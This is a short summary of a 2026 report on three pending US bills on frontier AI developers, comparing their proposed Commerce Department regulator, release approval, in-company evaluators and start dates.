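According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three American proposals pending in December 2026 would apply to frontier developers regardless of ownership, and each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures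 would not start for 18 months.
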